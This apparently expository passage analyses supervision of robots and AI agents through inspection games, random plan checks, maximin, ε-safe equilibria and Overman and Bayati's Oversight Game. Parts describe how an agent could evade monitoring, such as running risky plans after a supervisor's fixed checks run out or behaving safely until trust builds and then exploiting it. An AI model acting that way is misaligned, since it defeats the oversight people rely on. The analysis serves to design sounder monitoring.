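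Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this fragility is typical. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is equally good for the follower and worse for the leader. If a game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. They also find that the gap in the leader's payoff between the two replies is rarely small when the range of possible payoffs for the leader is large. In the delivery robot's game, the gap is 11.86 points. They advise choosing a different mixed strategy, at some distance from the point where the follower's replies tie.

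### Keeping the promise to check

If the robot always complies, a supervisor who checks 43% of its plans will never find anything wrong. Each check lowers the supervisor's payoff by 0.95, and skipping one does not change the plan the robot has already made. The supervisor is therefore always tempted to stop checking, and if the robot expects them to stop, deterrence fails. Von Stengel notes that the inspector evidently needs commitment power for this reason.

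He suggests using a "roulette wheel", or another device with verifiable probabilities, to decide when to inspect. For a delivery robot, this could be a program that selects 43% of tasks at random and stops the robot from starting them until somebody has approved the plan. The supervisor would then have to override the program to skip a check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points to another solution from the economics of auditing, in which an organisation that cannot bind itself delegates monitoring to someone it rewards separately. This can restore commitment, but it also gives the monitor a chance to collude with whoever they monitor. Two people could collude more easily than a person and a robot, although the company that rents out the robot could also make a deal with the monitor.

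The draws must also be independent from one task to the next. If the supervisor checked the first 43 of every 100 plans, the robot would run the risky plan on the other 57. A fixed number of randomly timed checks has a milder version of the same problem. In von Stengel's multi-stage game, the inspectee can count the inspections, and once they run out, it violates in every remaining period until it has carried out all its intended violations. A supervisor limited to 43 checks in a day of 100 tasks might use the last one in mid-afternoon and leave the remaining tasks unchecked. A new draw for every task avoids this, but the supervisor must then be ready to do more than 43 checks on some days.

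Zahedi and colleagues describe a related danger in long working relationships. A robot could behave safely until the supervisor stops observing, then exploit that trust when the stakes are high. The robot gains from this only if the supervisor relaxes after clean checks instead of keeping to the announced rate.

### What the robot and the supervisor have to know

Avenhaus and Canty (1996) observe in *Inspector Leadership* that, in practice, inspectees choose legal behaviour in the vast majority of cases. They analyse deterrence through a verification strategy that the inspector announces in advance "and in a credible way". The robot must therefore know the checking rate and believe it. In the one-off monitoring game, the announcement is the robot's only evidence of that rate.

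The robot could estimate the rate of checks from experience, but 100 tasks give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 43%, the observed share of checks falls below the 42.6% threshold almost half the time. A supervisor who wanted to keep the chance of this under 5% would have to check about 51% of plans. A run of unchecked plans can also undermine the robot's belief about the rate, because it could be due to chance or to the supervisor no longer having time to check. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a similar problem, in which a firm does not know whether its inspector can still carry out audits and learns about this from whether audits take place.

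The supervisor must know the robot's costs. The required rate is the robot's saving from an unobserved risky plan divided by what it loses if a check catches that plan, here 4.26 divided by 10. If the safe plan cost the robot 16 points instead of 14, for example because the corridor was longer, the required rate would be 62.6%. If the supervisor still checked at 43%, based on the old figure, the robot would run the risky plan on every task and the supervisor would miss 57% of the violations. Zahedi and colleagues suggest estimating the costs from a simplified planning problem when the real one is too large to solve, and accept that the resulting monitoring strategy may be sub-optimal. Overestimating the robot's saving wastes some checks, but underestimating it means that the checks no longer deter the robot.

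A robot that does many kinds of jobs will save more on some than on others, and a single rate will not deter it on all of them unless the penalty varies too. Von Stengel proves a result of this kind for an inspector who does not see violations in periods without an inspection, and so cannot tell how much the inspectee stands to gain from the next violation. The same inspection schedule is optimal for every possible gain only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. For the delivery robot, this suggests penalising a rejected shortcut more heavily when it would have saved more.

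The calculations so far also assume that checks are perfect. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), whose main application is nuclear safeguards, includes models in which inspectors miss violations or raise false alarms. Both errors weaken deterrence, because misses give the robot more to gain from the risky plan and false alarms give it less to gain from the safe one. If a supervisor notices the tray problem in only 90% of the risky plans they check, and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones, with the usual penalty for the robot, the required checking rate rises from 42.6% to about 51%.

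### A robot that is unsure whether its supervisor objects

Zahedi and colleagues state that they calculate the published boundary for an objecting supervisor, which amounts to assuming that the robot is certain to face one. In the full game, the robot does not know which type of supervisor it has, and only an objecting one would reject the risky plan. If objecting supervisors check a share c of plans, the risky plan gives the robot an expected payoff of −13.54 − 10c(1 − r), and the robot prefers the safe plan only if c is greater than 0.426/(1 − r).

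| Share who accept the risky plan (r) | Plan checks needed to deter the robot | Objecting supervisor's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 85.2% | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | No rate is enough | 1.84 if they check every plan |

In the worked example r is 0.5, so the required rate is twice the published rate. Random checks then cost the supervisor 0.81, compared with 0.95 for checking everything, so most of the saving is gone. An objecting supervisor has to check more when the other supervisors are more tolerant.

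When r is above about 0.57, no rate of plan checks deters the robot. Checking every plan still protects supervisors who object, because they reject the plan before it starts, but the robot then fails its task each time and the supervisor bears the costs of both the check and the rejection. Watching executions would deter the robot up to an r of about 0.67, but at r = 0.6 the supervisor would have to watch 82% of them, which costs 6.6 per task. Doubling the penalty to 40 would cost the supervisor much less, because checking 36% of plans would then deter the robot at r = 0.6.

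The announcement itself might solve the problem. A supervisor who accepts the tray gains nothing from checking, so only one who objects has a reason to commit to checking 43% of plans. A robot that recognises this will take the announcement as proof that its supervisor objects, and the published boundary then applies. This works only if supervisors set their own rates and know beforehand whether the plan would break their rules. If an organisation sets one rate for all its supervisors, a robot can't infer from that rate whether its own supervisor objects. The organisation could instead have each supervisor tell the robot whether the tray is acceptable. That would halve the checks an objecting supervisor has to make at r = 0.5, and robots whose supervisors accept the tray could use it.

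### Followers who make mistakes

The robot must also respond rationally. Zahedi and colleagues' guarantee holds for a robot "being a rational agent", and at a rate of 43%, a robot that ran the risky plan anyway would go uncaught more often than not.

Researchers have studied this weakness most closely in security games, where a defender commits to a random patrol schedule and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Since August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such a game to schedule its security staff. The software assumed that attackers observe the schedule perfectly and respond optimally. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested what happens when people play the attacker. They compared six ways of choosing the defender's strategy in four settings based on the airport, and varied how well the attackers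 could observe the defender. The experiment had 218 people play 2,960 games.

Their own method did best when it combined robustness with *anchoring*. Robustness means preparing for the worst reply within a range of nearly optimal ones. Anchoring is the tendency of people with little information to start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely. This version earned the defender significantly higher rewards than the existing methods. In some cases, the strategy that was optimal against a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the simple baselines of choosing all actions with equal probability or playing the maximin strategy.

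These results carry over to robots only in part. Anchoring is a human bias, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in a planning program that reads an announced rate. The argument for robustness carries over better, because a robot's planner also works with approximate costs and may misestimate the checking rate.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) develops the robust approach into a general theory. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any reply whose payoff is within a margin δ of the best one, and prepares for whichever of those replies is worst for the leader. The leader doesn't need to know why the follower deviates, which could be because it misread the leader's strategy, failed to find its best reply, or has payoffs the leader got wrong. Under a mild condition on the game, the leader's loss compared with the ideal case is at most proportional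 to δ when δ is small, so the leader loses little if the follower is nearly rational.

For the delivery robot facing a known objector, the supervisor must check a share of at least 0.426 + δ/10 of plans. Each point of the margin δ raises the checking rate by ten percentage points and lowers the supervisor's payoff by 0.095 per task. To allow for a robot that might give up as much as one point, which covers misreading the checking rate by ten percentage points, the supervisor would check 52.6% of plans. It would lose 0.50 per task to checking, about half of what it would lose by checking everything. Choosing 53% over 43% is easy, because a supervisor who saves the extra 0.09 risks losing about 12 points on every task.

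Gan and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the robust strategy is computationally intractable in general, whereas the ordinary leader's strategy is easy to compute when there is one follower of a known type. The ordinary problem also becomes hard when there are several followers. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a principal who commits to auditing several agents with different incentives, and adopts a pessimistic notion of robustness. It notes that finding the best commitment is hard even with two followers. A supervisor with two plans to compare can work out the rate by hand, but one responsible for a fleet of robots with different costs would probably have to settle for an approximation and a wider margin.

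No margin helps against errors unrelated to incentives. Suppose a software fault makes the robot run the risky plan on 1% of tasks, however often the supervisor checks. At a checking rate of 43%, an objecting supervisor misses a violation on 0.57% of tasks, which gives a 44% chance of at least one missed violation in 100 tasks. If the fault occurred on more than about 5% of tasks, the supervisor would do best to check every plan. Below that level, the supervisor does better on average with random checks, but they no longer guarantee safety. Guaranteeing it requires checking every plan or removing the risky plan from the robot's options.

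## Safety as the best worst-case payoff

Random checks deter a robot only if it knows the checking rate and responds to it rationally. A maximin strategy requires neither, and players can compute it using only their own payoffs.

In the monitoring game, the robot's worst payoff from the risky plan is −26.54, which it gets if the supervisor watches the execution and stops it, while the safe plan always gives −17.80. The robot's maximin strategy is therefore to run the safe plan every time, as Zahedi and colleagues want. But this strategy protects the robot's payoff, and it helps supervisors only because the robot loses so much when they stop it. If the designers halved the penalty for failing from 20 to 10, the worst payoff from the risky plan would rise to −16.54, and the robot's maximin strategy would be to run the risky plan every time.

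### Securing what an equilibrium pays

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrates maximin reasoning with two chess moves. One wins a pawn against every reply, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A maximin player chooses the pawn because its worst outcome is better. In two-player zero-sum games such as chess and two-handed poker, a maximin player who alternates sides cannot lose on average.

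The case for maximin play in other games began with examples in which it secures as much as an equilibrium pays. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, discuss one that Harsanyi described in 1964:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player plays x with probability 0.8 and the column player chooses between two actions with equal probability, giving them expected payoffs of 1.5 and 1.6 respectively. The row player can guarantee the same expected payoff of 1.5 by playing x with probability 0.25 instead. The equilibrium strategy gives the row player only 0.4 if the column player plays y, so it is riskier without offering a higher expected payoff. Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable" and defended maximin play in them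 as rational. Aumann (1985) found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in these circumstances, in *On the Non-transferable Utility Value*.

The main objection is that the two maximin strategies do not form an equilibrium. A column player who expects the row player's maximin strategy does better by always playing x, which yields 3.25 instead of 1.6. The row player then still gets 1.5, but could get 3 by also playing x.

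Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, looked for the same pattern in computer science problems, where machines fail and designers want to assume as little as possible about other agents. In one problem, two agents each send a message over a fast line or a slow one, and a line's value to each agent halves if both choose it. Suppose the fast line is worth 10 and the slow one 8. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent picks the fast line two times out of three and expects 6.67. An agent that picks it four times out of nine expects 6.67 whatever the other agent does. The equilibrium strategy yields an expected value of only 6 if the other agent always takes the fast line.

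Tennenholtz proves that, in every game with two players and two actions each, a player's maximin strategy guarantees the player's equilibrium payoff, provided that no action dominates another, no two actions tie, and the maximin strategy is mixed. The opponent's equilibrium mix gives the player the same payoff whatever the player does, so the player still gets the equilibrium payoff after switching to the maximin mix. Because the maximin mix gives the player the same payoff against any strategy, the equilibrium payoff is also the guaranteed payoff.

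The result can fail when the maximin strategy is pure, as it does for the supervisor in the monitoring game. Their maximin strategy is to check every plan, which guarantees −1.835, well below the −0.99 they expect in equilibrium. The robot's maximin strategy, the safe plan, is also pure, but it guarantees the equilibrium payoff because it gives −17.80 whatever the supervisor does.

When a player can't guarantee the full equilibrium payoff, Tennenholtz asks what fraction of it they can guarantee. When many agents share two lines, each can guarantee 8/9 of it. With two lines of arbitrary speeds, the fraction is at least 3/4, and in a basic first-price auction it is 1/e, or about 37%.

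### The price of caution

Maximin play sacrifices the most payoff when the players' interests coincide. Suppose two robots vote on which of them should lead a task. Each gets 10 if both vote for robot A, 1 if both vote for robot B, and nothing if they disagree. By Tennenholtz's formula, the maximin strategy is to vote for A only one time in eleven, because voting mostly for B protects a robot against a partner who votes for B. This guarantees a robot 0.91 on average, and each robot gets the same average when both play this way. Each would get 10 if both voted for A, which is also an equilibrium.

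Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that treating everyone as an opponent doesn't always lower a player's payoff in games with room for mutual gain. In one of their games, with three actions per player, the only equilibrium gives each player 5.75, while two maximin players get 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. Another game has two equilibria, and players who aim for different ones get nothing. If they choose which to aim for at random, they average 1.75, less than the 2 that each could have guaranteed with maximin.

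They also prove that if both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, mutual maximin play makes both players better off than any equilibrium does across a whole region of games, not just in isolated cases. This is impossible when each player has only two actions. Games that favour equilibrium play are just as robust, and in a count of symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, neither rule did better overall.

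Watching executions is never the supervisor's best action, so the monitoring game reduces to two actions for each player. If both play maximin, the robot always runs the safe plan and the supervisor always checks. The robot's payoff is the same as in equilibrium, and the supervisor loses 0.95 instead of 0.99. But a supervisor who commits to random checks loses only 0.41, less than half the loss under maximin.

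Another of their results is a problem for using maximin play to get safety. Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action leaves every best response, and so every equilibrium, unchanged, but it can change the maximin strategy completely. Suppose the robot received 3 extra points whenever its supervisor checked or watched, whichever plan it had made. The mixed equilibrium and the trust boundary would stay the same, but the robot's maximin strategy would now run the risky plan 23% of the time, because an unobserved safe plan would be one of the outcomes it needs to guard against. This strategy would guarantee the robot an expected payoff of −16.82, about a point more than always running the safe plan would.

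### Opponents who are hostile with probability ε

In Ganzfried's ε-safe equilibrium, a compromise between equilibrium play and maximin play, each player i has an overall strategy σᵢ made of two parts:

σᵢ = εᵢτᵢ + (1 − εᵢ)ρᵢ

The rational part, ρᵢ, is a best response to the other player's overall strategy. The hostile part, τᵢ, minimises the other player's payoff, given that player's overall strategy. A player seeking advice would normally set their own ε to zero and choose the opponent's ε from what they know about the opponent. With more than two players, one player seeks advice and everyone else is hostile towards that player with some probability.

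An opponent can be hostile without being malicious or stupid. Ganzfried points out that it may have a different model of the game or be following a different equilibrium. A supervisor whose costs differ from the robot's estimates would be one example.

Ganzfried proves that an ε-safe equilibrium always exists by splitting each player into a hostile part and a rational part, which turns a two-player game into a four-player game. The rational part of player 1 receives player 1's expected payoff against the two parts of player 2, weighted ε₂ and 1 − ε₂. The hostile part of player 1 receives the negative of player 2's expected payoff against the same weighted pair. The payoffs for player 2's parts are defined the same way. The new game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, and combining each player's parts with their weights gives an ε-safe equilibrium of the original game.

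Finding an ε-safe equilibrium is *PPAD-hard*. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no known method is fast on every large case, and finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any of them. Ganzfried shows that a fast method for finding ε-safe equilibria would also find Nash equilibria. The proof starts with any two-player game and gives each player an extra action that leaves both worse off than any outcome of the original game. The rational parts never choose this action and the hostile parts always do. Hostility then has the same effect on every original action, so the rational parts must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. By contrast, a maximin strategy for a two-player game is easy to compute by linear programming.

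The exact algorithm turns the definition into a list of constraints for a standard solver. For each action and each part of a player, a yes-or-no variable either forces the action's probability to zero or requires the action to be as good as any other for that part. The approximate algorithm is a form of *fictitious play*, in which each part repeatedly picks its best reply to the other side's average play so far. Ganzfried tested both on random games with ε = 0.05 for each opponent, using 10,000 rounds for the approximation:

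| Algorithm | Players | Actions each | Average time | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 10 | 0.06 s | – |
| Exact | 2 | 25 | 3.8 s | – |
| Exact | 3 | 4 | 4.9 s | – |
| Exact | 3 | 5 | 469 s | – |
| Approximate, one start | 2 | 25 | 0.03 s | 0.049 |
| Approximate, best of ten starts | 2 | 25 | 1.1 s | 0.006 |
| Approximate, best of ten starts | 3 | 25 | 36 s | 0.043 |

The error is the payoff that a player or part could still gain by switching to its best reply, in games whose payoffs run from 0 to 1. These errors are small, but the approximation is a problem for sure safety. With one start, it begins from equal probabilities and averages over all rounds, so the starting strategy still has a weight of 1 in 10,001 at the end. A robot with two plans would run the risky one, on average, at least once in about 20,000 tasks, even if that plan had never been a best reply.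 Designers could remove these leftover probabilities by hand, but they would have to know which ones to remove.

Two older ideas resemble the ε-safe equilibrium in name or aim. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that survives when players make mistakes with vanishingly small probability. In an ε-safe equilibrium, the probability can be large, the mistakes are the most harmful possible, and the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. In research on poker and other two-player zero-sum games, an *ε-safe strategy* has a worst-case expected payoff within ε of the value of the game. There, ε is how much payoff a player will risk to exploit a weak opponent, not a probability of hostility.

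### ε-safe play in Chicken and in a security game

In Chicken, a hostile southbound driver always goes straight. Ganzfried finds that if the northbound driver's own ε is zero, swerving 90% of the time, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, is an ε-safe equilibrium strategy when the southbound driver's probability of being hostile is at most 0.1. When that probability is 0.1 or more, always swerving is an ε-safe equilibrium strategy. The northbound driver is willing to randomise only if the southbound driver goes straight 10% of the time in total. Below the threshold, a rational southbound driver goes straight just often enough to bring the total to 10%. Above it, the chance of meeting a hostile driver already exceeds 10%, so the northbound driver does better by always swerving.

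Below the threshold, though, the concept doesn't settle what to do. Working through the definition for ε = 0.05 gives three ε-safe equilibria:

| Northbound driver | Rational part of southbound driver | Northbound driver's expected payoff | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves 90% of the time | Swerves about 95% of the time | −0.1 | 1% |
| Always swerves | Always goes straight | −1 | 0 |
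| Always goes straight | Always swerves | 0.45 | 5% |

The equilibrium with the highest payoff for the northbound driver is also the most dangerous. In another of Ganzfried's examples, the northbound driver is hostile with probability 0.05 and the southbound driver with probability 0.15. The northbound driver swerves 95% of the time and the southbound driver never does, so they crash in 5% of their meetings, five times as often as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

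His second example is a security game in which a defender guards one of three targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Attack on target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard target 1** | 4 | −1 | −7 |
| **Guard target 2** | −5 | 2 | −1 |
| **Guard target 3** | −9 | −1 | 9 |

The attacker has payoffs of their own, which are not simply the reverse of these. The defender's ε-safe strategy depends on how likely the attacker is to be hostile. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, gives the lowest expected payoff that each strategy can produce:

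| Chance of a hostile attacker | Probability of guarding targets 1, 2, 3 | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 (Nash strategy) | 0.314, 0.466, 0.220 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.444, 0.367, 0.190 | −1.77 |
| 0.569 to 1 (maximin strategy) | 0.614, 0.013, 0.373 | −0.96 |

The two thresholds come from the attacker's equilibrium mix, which is 31.4% on target 1, 43.1% on target 2 and 25.5% on target 3. Against the Nash strategy, a hostile attacker always chooses target 1, and the rational part can restore the mix only while hostility stays below 31.4%. In the middle range, the hostile part attacks targets 1 and 3, which together make up 56.9% of the mix, and this gives the second threshold.

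The defender has little need in this game for the middle strategy, which Ganzfried presents as a compromise. The defender's payoff in the Nash equilibrium is −0.96, exactly what the maximin strategy guarantees, so the defender could play maximin at every level of ε and give up nothing in equilibrium. A good worst-case payoff can also be a poor guide to outcomes. The maximin strategy guards target 2 only 1.3% of the time, because the defender loses just 1 point if an attack there succeeds, so an attacker who chooses target 2 will almost always find it unguarded.

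The monitoring game also has a threshold for each side. A supervisor who wanted to hurt the robot would watch the execution and stop the risky plan partway. If the robot puts the chance of such a supervisor below about 33%, it still runs the risky plan 5% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, because only that rate keeps a rational supervisor willing to randomise. Above 33%, it always runs the safe plan. A supervisor should check every plan once the chance of a hostile robot exceeds 5%. Below that, they still check 43% of plans, their equilibrium rate, and some violations go unseen.

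### The human as the robot's adversary

Robot planners have applied worst-case reasoning to physical collisions for years. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the predominant method, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. It treats the encounter as a zero-sum game in which the person tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to avoid one.

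The calculation runs backwards from the states in which robot and person have collided. Each step determines whether the robot has a control, such as braking or steering, that avoids a collision even if the person moves in the most harmful way. The result is the *backward reachable tube*, the set of positions and speeds from which an adversarial person could force a collision within a set time. The robot's ordinary planner drives until the robot reaches the edge of the tube, where a safety monitor takes over and applies the best avoiding control.

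The guaranteed outcome is that, outside the tube, the robot can avoid a collision on every run, not just on average. This meets the standard of sure safety as long as the motion model is right, the sensors are accurate, and the person stays within the assumed limits on speed and steering. The guarantee covers only harms that designers can describe as a set of physical states, so it would not cover a supervisor's objection to carrying coffee and a parcel on one tray.

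The drawback is excessive caution. At a roundabout, the tube includes every state from which the oncoming driver could hit the robot if they tried, so the monitor stops the robot from merging in front of drivers who would have made room. Tian and colleagues shrink the tube by guarding only against actions that are likely enough under a model of human drivers. The robot keeps estimating whether the driver is leading or yielding and how well the model fits, and it restores the full tube when the fit is poor. This makes the robot more efficient, but the safety guarantee now depends on the model being right. A driver who has behaved predictably can still do something excluded under the model, and the robot can detect the error only after the driver has acted.

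The exact calculation is also very slow. Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, report that it took over an hour in a simple driving simulation, and they could not run it at all for two robot arms sharing a workspace. Their own method is an approximation in two stages:

1. It replaces the real problem with one in which motion is linear and costs are quadratic. Standard equations then give a starting trajectory for the robot and a worst-case trajectory for the person.
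2. It improves both by random search. An inner loop makes small changes to the person's trajectory and keeps those that raise the robot's cost. An outer loop changes the robot's trajectory and keeps those that lower it. Both loops sometimes accept a worse change, so as not to get stuck.

The robot repeats the search at every time step. The 2025 version searched for a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game and assumed that one existed. In the 2026 version, Christie and Losey drop that assumption and look for a trajectory that achieves the game's *upper value*, the lowest cost the robot can guarantee if it commits to a trajectory first and the person then responds in the most harmful way. Because the target is a single trajectory rather than a random choice among several, the guarantee would hold on every run if the search found that trajectory.

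The search finds the best trajectory only with some probability. For well-behaved costs, the chance of ending within a distance r of it is roughly at least 1 − 2e^(−βr²/2), less a term that shrinks as the search runs longer, where β sets how rarely the search accepts a worse change. With β = 10 and r = 1, this bound approaches 99% as the search continues. For less regular problems, the bound depends on features of the cost that designers would rarely know. According to the 2025 version, the refined trajectory can be worse than the starting one, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the method is at least as good as existing approximations in the worst case. A search that stops early may also miss the person's most harmful action, which would make the robot's plan look safer than it is.

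Designers can set a margin λ that limits how far the imagined person strays from a predicted path. In simulations with up to ten people, a larger λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. In a study with 24 people, a drone using the method came too close to them significantly less often than one using a competing planner.

The method minimises a total cost, and a collision is only one part of it. In the driving simulation, the cost at each step is the squared distance to the goal, plus a penalty for effort, plus a penalty for being near the person, which is capped at a fixed constant. If a detour adds more than that constant to the total, the trajectory with the best worst case may pass straight through where the person is standing. Designers can raise the constant, but as long as it is finite, a large enough reduction in the other terms will outweigh it.

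### Whose worst case

In the monitoring game, Zahedi and colleagues want to rule out the outcome that gives the robot its highest payoff, not its lowest. Maximin play would protect supervisors only if designers replaced the robot's payoff with the supervisors' payoff.

The simplest replacement is a payoff of −1 if the robot completes a plan that breaks its supervisor's rules, and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the supervisor objects to the risky plan but isn't looking, so a robot that runs it with probability p has an expected payoff of −p. The robot can guarantee 0 only if every possible supervisor accepts every plan it runs with positive probability, which is the condition in the support argument. The new payoff doesn't depend on fuel or time, so the robot also needs a rule for choosing among safe plans.

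Even with this payoff, maximin play differs from sure safety when no plan satisfies every supervisor. For example, one supervisor might forbid using the shared tray while another forbids making a second trip. Maximin play then chooses between the two plans by tossing a coin, which lowers the worst-case probability of a violation from 1 to 1/2 but doesn't guarantee safety under either supervisor.

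## Safety as a limit on which actions may be played

Designers can leave the robot's payoff unchanged and restrict what the robot may do. They first rule out the unsafe options, then look for an equilibrium among the strategies that remain.

### Equilibria under constraints

In a *constrained Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy meets the safety constraints, and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy unless the change breaks a constraint. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give this definition for agents that learn by trial and error, and note that algorithms for computing such equilibria are not well developed. They also describe Ganzfried's safe equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium that respects constraints, but his definition allows for an opponent who may be hostile and includes no constraints.

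The safety of such an equilibrium depends on the form of the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot knows that its supervisor objects to the tray. The designers count 20 points of harm whenever the robot makes the risky plan, and cap the expected harm at 0.2 points per task. The robot may then make the risky plan on up to 1% of tasks. At that rate the supervisor does best not to observe, because observing is worthwhile only above about 5%, and the unobserved robot makes the risky plan as often as the cap allows. If the designers ban the risky plan itself, that rate falls to zero.

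| Constraint on the robot | Risky plans | Plans checked | Robot's payoff | Supervisor's payoff | Unseen violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mixed equilibrium) | 5% | 43% | −17.80 | −0.99 | 2.9% |
| Expected harm of at most 0.2 | 1% | None | −17.76 | −0.20 | 1% |
| No risky plan, ever | None | None | −17.80 | 0 | None |

Compared with the mixed equilibrium, the ban leaves the robot's payoff unchanged and raises the supervisor's by 0.99 points per task. The supervisor also loses less under the ban than by committing to random checks, which means a loss of 0.41 points. But something has to enforce the ban while nobody is watching.

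The cap leads to randomising because neither pure strategy produces exactly the amount of harm it allows. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Eitan Altman, who proved that a finite problem with limits on average cost always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though the policy may have to randomise. Penalising harm does not remove the need to randomise. If the robot loses λ for each point of harm, the risky plan gains it 4.26 − 20λ. It runs that plan every time if λ is below 0.213 and never if λ is above it. At exactly 0.213 the two plans are equally good, so the penalty alone cannot make the robot run the risky plan 1% of the time. Many training methods raise the penalty when harm exceeds the cap and lower it when harm falls below, and the agent may break the cap while the penalty is still adjusting.

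In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, introduced by Gérard Debreu, each player's permitted choices depend on what the others choose. Suppose the designers cap unseen violations at 1% of tasks and bind both players to the cap. If the supervisor checks a share c of plans and the robot runs the risky plan with probability p, they must keep p(1 − c) at or below 0.01. In one equilibrium, the supervisor never checks and p is 1%. In another, the supervisor checks 42% of plans and p is 1.7%. The supervisor would prefer to check less, but that would break the cap, as would any increase in p by the robot. Every combination between these two that exactly meets the cap is also an equilibrium. The supervisor loses 0.20 per task in the first equilibrium and 0.61 in the second, so the cap does not determine how the burden of meeting it is shared.

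### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, apply a ban on unsafe actions to an AI agent and a human overseer. They start with a trained agent and do not alter it. At each step, its fixed policy proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses *play*, which means acting without consulting the human, or *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses *trust* or *oversee*. The two choices determine which action the system executes:

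| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action | The proposed action |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action | Whatever the oversight procedure returns |

The oversight procedure can keep the proposed action, substitute another or shut the system down, but only if the agent asks for oversight. Overman and Bayati exclude forced overrides to model settings in which they would be impractical or impossible. The human in this game therefore has less power than the supervisor in the monitoring game, who can check and reject any plan.

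For their main safety result, they give both players the same reward at every step:

R = −λ × [an unsafe action runs] − c_ask × [the agent asks] − c_over × [the human oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The players maximise the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. To set this reward, designers need a list of unsafe actions for each state and the two costs of oversight, but not the reward used to train the original agent.

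A *joint policy* consists of one policy for the agent and one for the human. The safe set, Π_safe, contains every joint policy that, starting from a given state, has zero probability of ever executing an unsafe action. The safe set therefore limits the support, meaning the actions the system may execute with positive probability, as the support argument requires.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that Π_safe is not empty and takes π\*, a safe joint policy with the lowest expected oversight cost. It has three parts:

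1. Under π\*, the probability of an unsafe action is zero.
2. No other safe joint policy has a lower expected oversight cost.
3. Neither player can increase the shared reward by a change of policy that keeps the joint policy safe.

The first two parts follow from the choice of π\*. For the third, the violation term is zero throughout the safe set, so the shared reward there is the negative of the oversight cost. Since π\* has the lowest oversight cost of any safe joint policy, no safe deviation can raise the reward. Overman and Bayati call π\* a *safe minimum-oversight equilibrium*.

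A one-step example shows how much this guarantees. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe, a violation costs 20, and asking and overseeing cost 1 each. Oversight replaces the unsafe action with a safe one. The shared rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −20 | −21 |
| **Agent asks** | −21 | −2 |

The only safe joint policy is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee, both with certainty. Neither player can deviate alone and remain safe, so the third part of the theorem holds trivially. With a penalty of 20, this policy is also stable in the unrestricted game. If the penalty were only 0.5, however, the agent would raise the shared reward from −2 to −1.5 by playing instead of asking. The theorem would still hold, because it considers only deviations that preserve safety.

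Playing and trusting is also an equilibrium, but an unsafe one. Asking prevents nothing if the human trusts, overseeing prevents nothing if the agent plays, and each lowers the payoff of the player who does it. No penalty is large enough to remove this equilibrium, but a larger one makes it easier to escape, because the agent prefers to ask once the chance of oversight exceeds c_ask/λ, which is 5% here. Two players who begin by choosing at random would therefore tend to move towards the safe pair, and Overman and Bayati's trained agents did learn to coordinate. But the general convergence result that Overman and Bayati rely on guarantees only that independent learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, which need not be the safe one.

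The theorem also requires that a safe joint policy exist, meaning that the oversight procedure can return something safe in every risky state the system can reach. Shutting down is not always safe, for example when a drone is in flight. The safe substitute may also be worse at the original task. Overman and Bayati show that if each substitute lowers expected task reward by at most ε compared with the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

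### Replacing the ban with a penalty

Designers might prefer to train agents with a large penalty instead of restricting them to a safe set. Overman and Bayati give a threshold for this. They assume that every unsafe joint policy leads to a violation with probability at least η. If

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η),

then every joint policy with the highest possible shared reward is safe, and has the lowest oversight cost among safe policies. Their proof compares the worst safe policy, which pays for asking and overseeing at every step, with an unsafe policy, which they take to lose at least λη.

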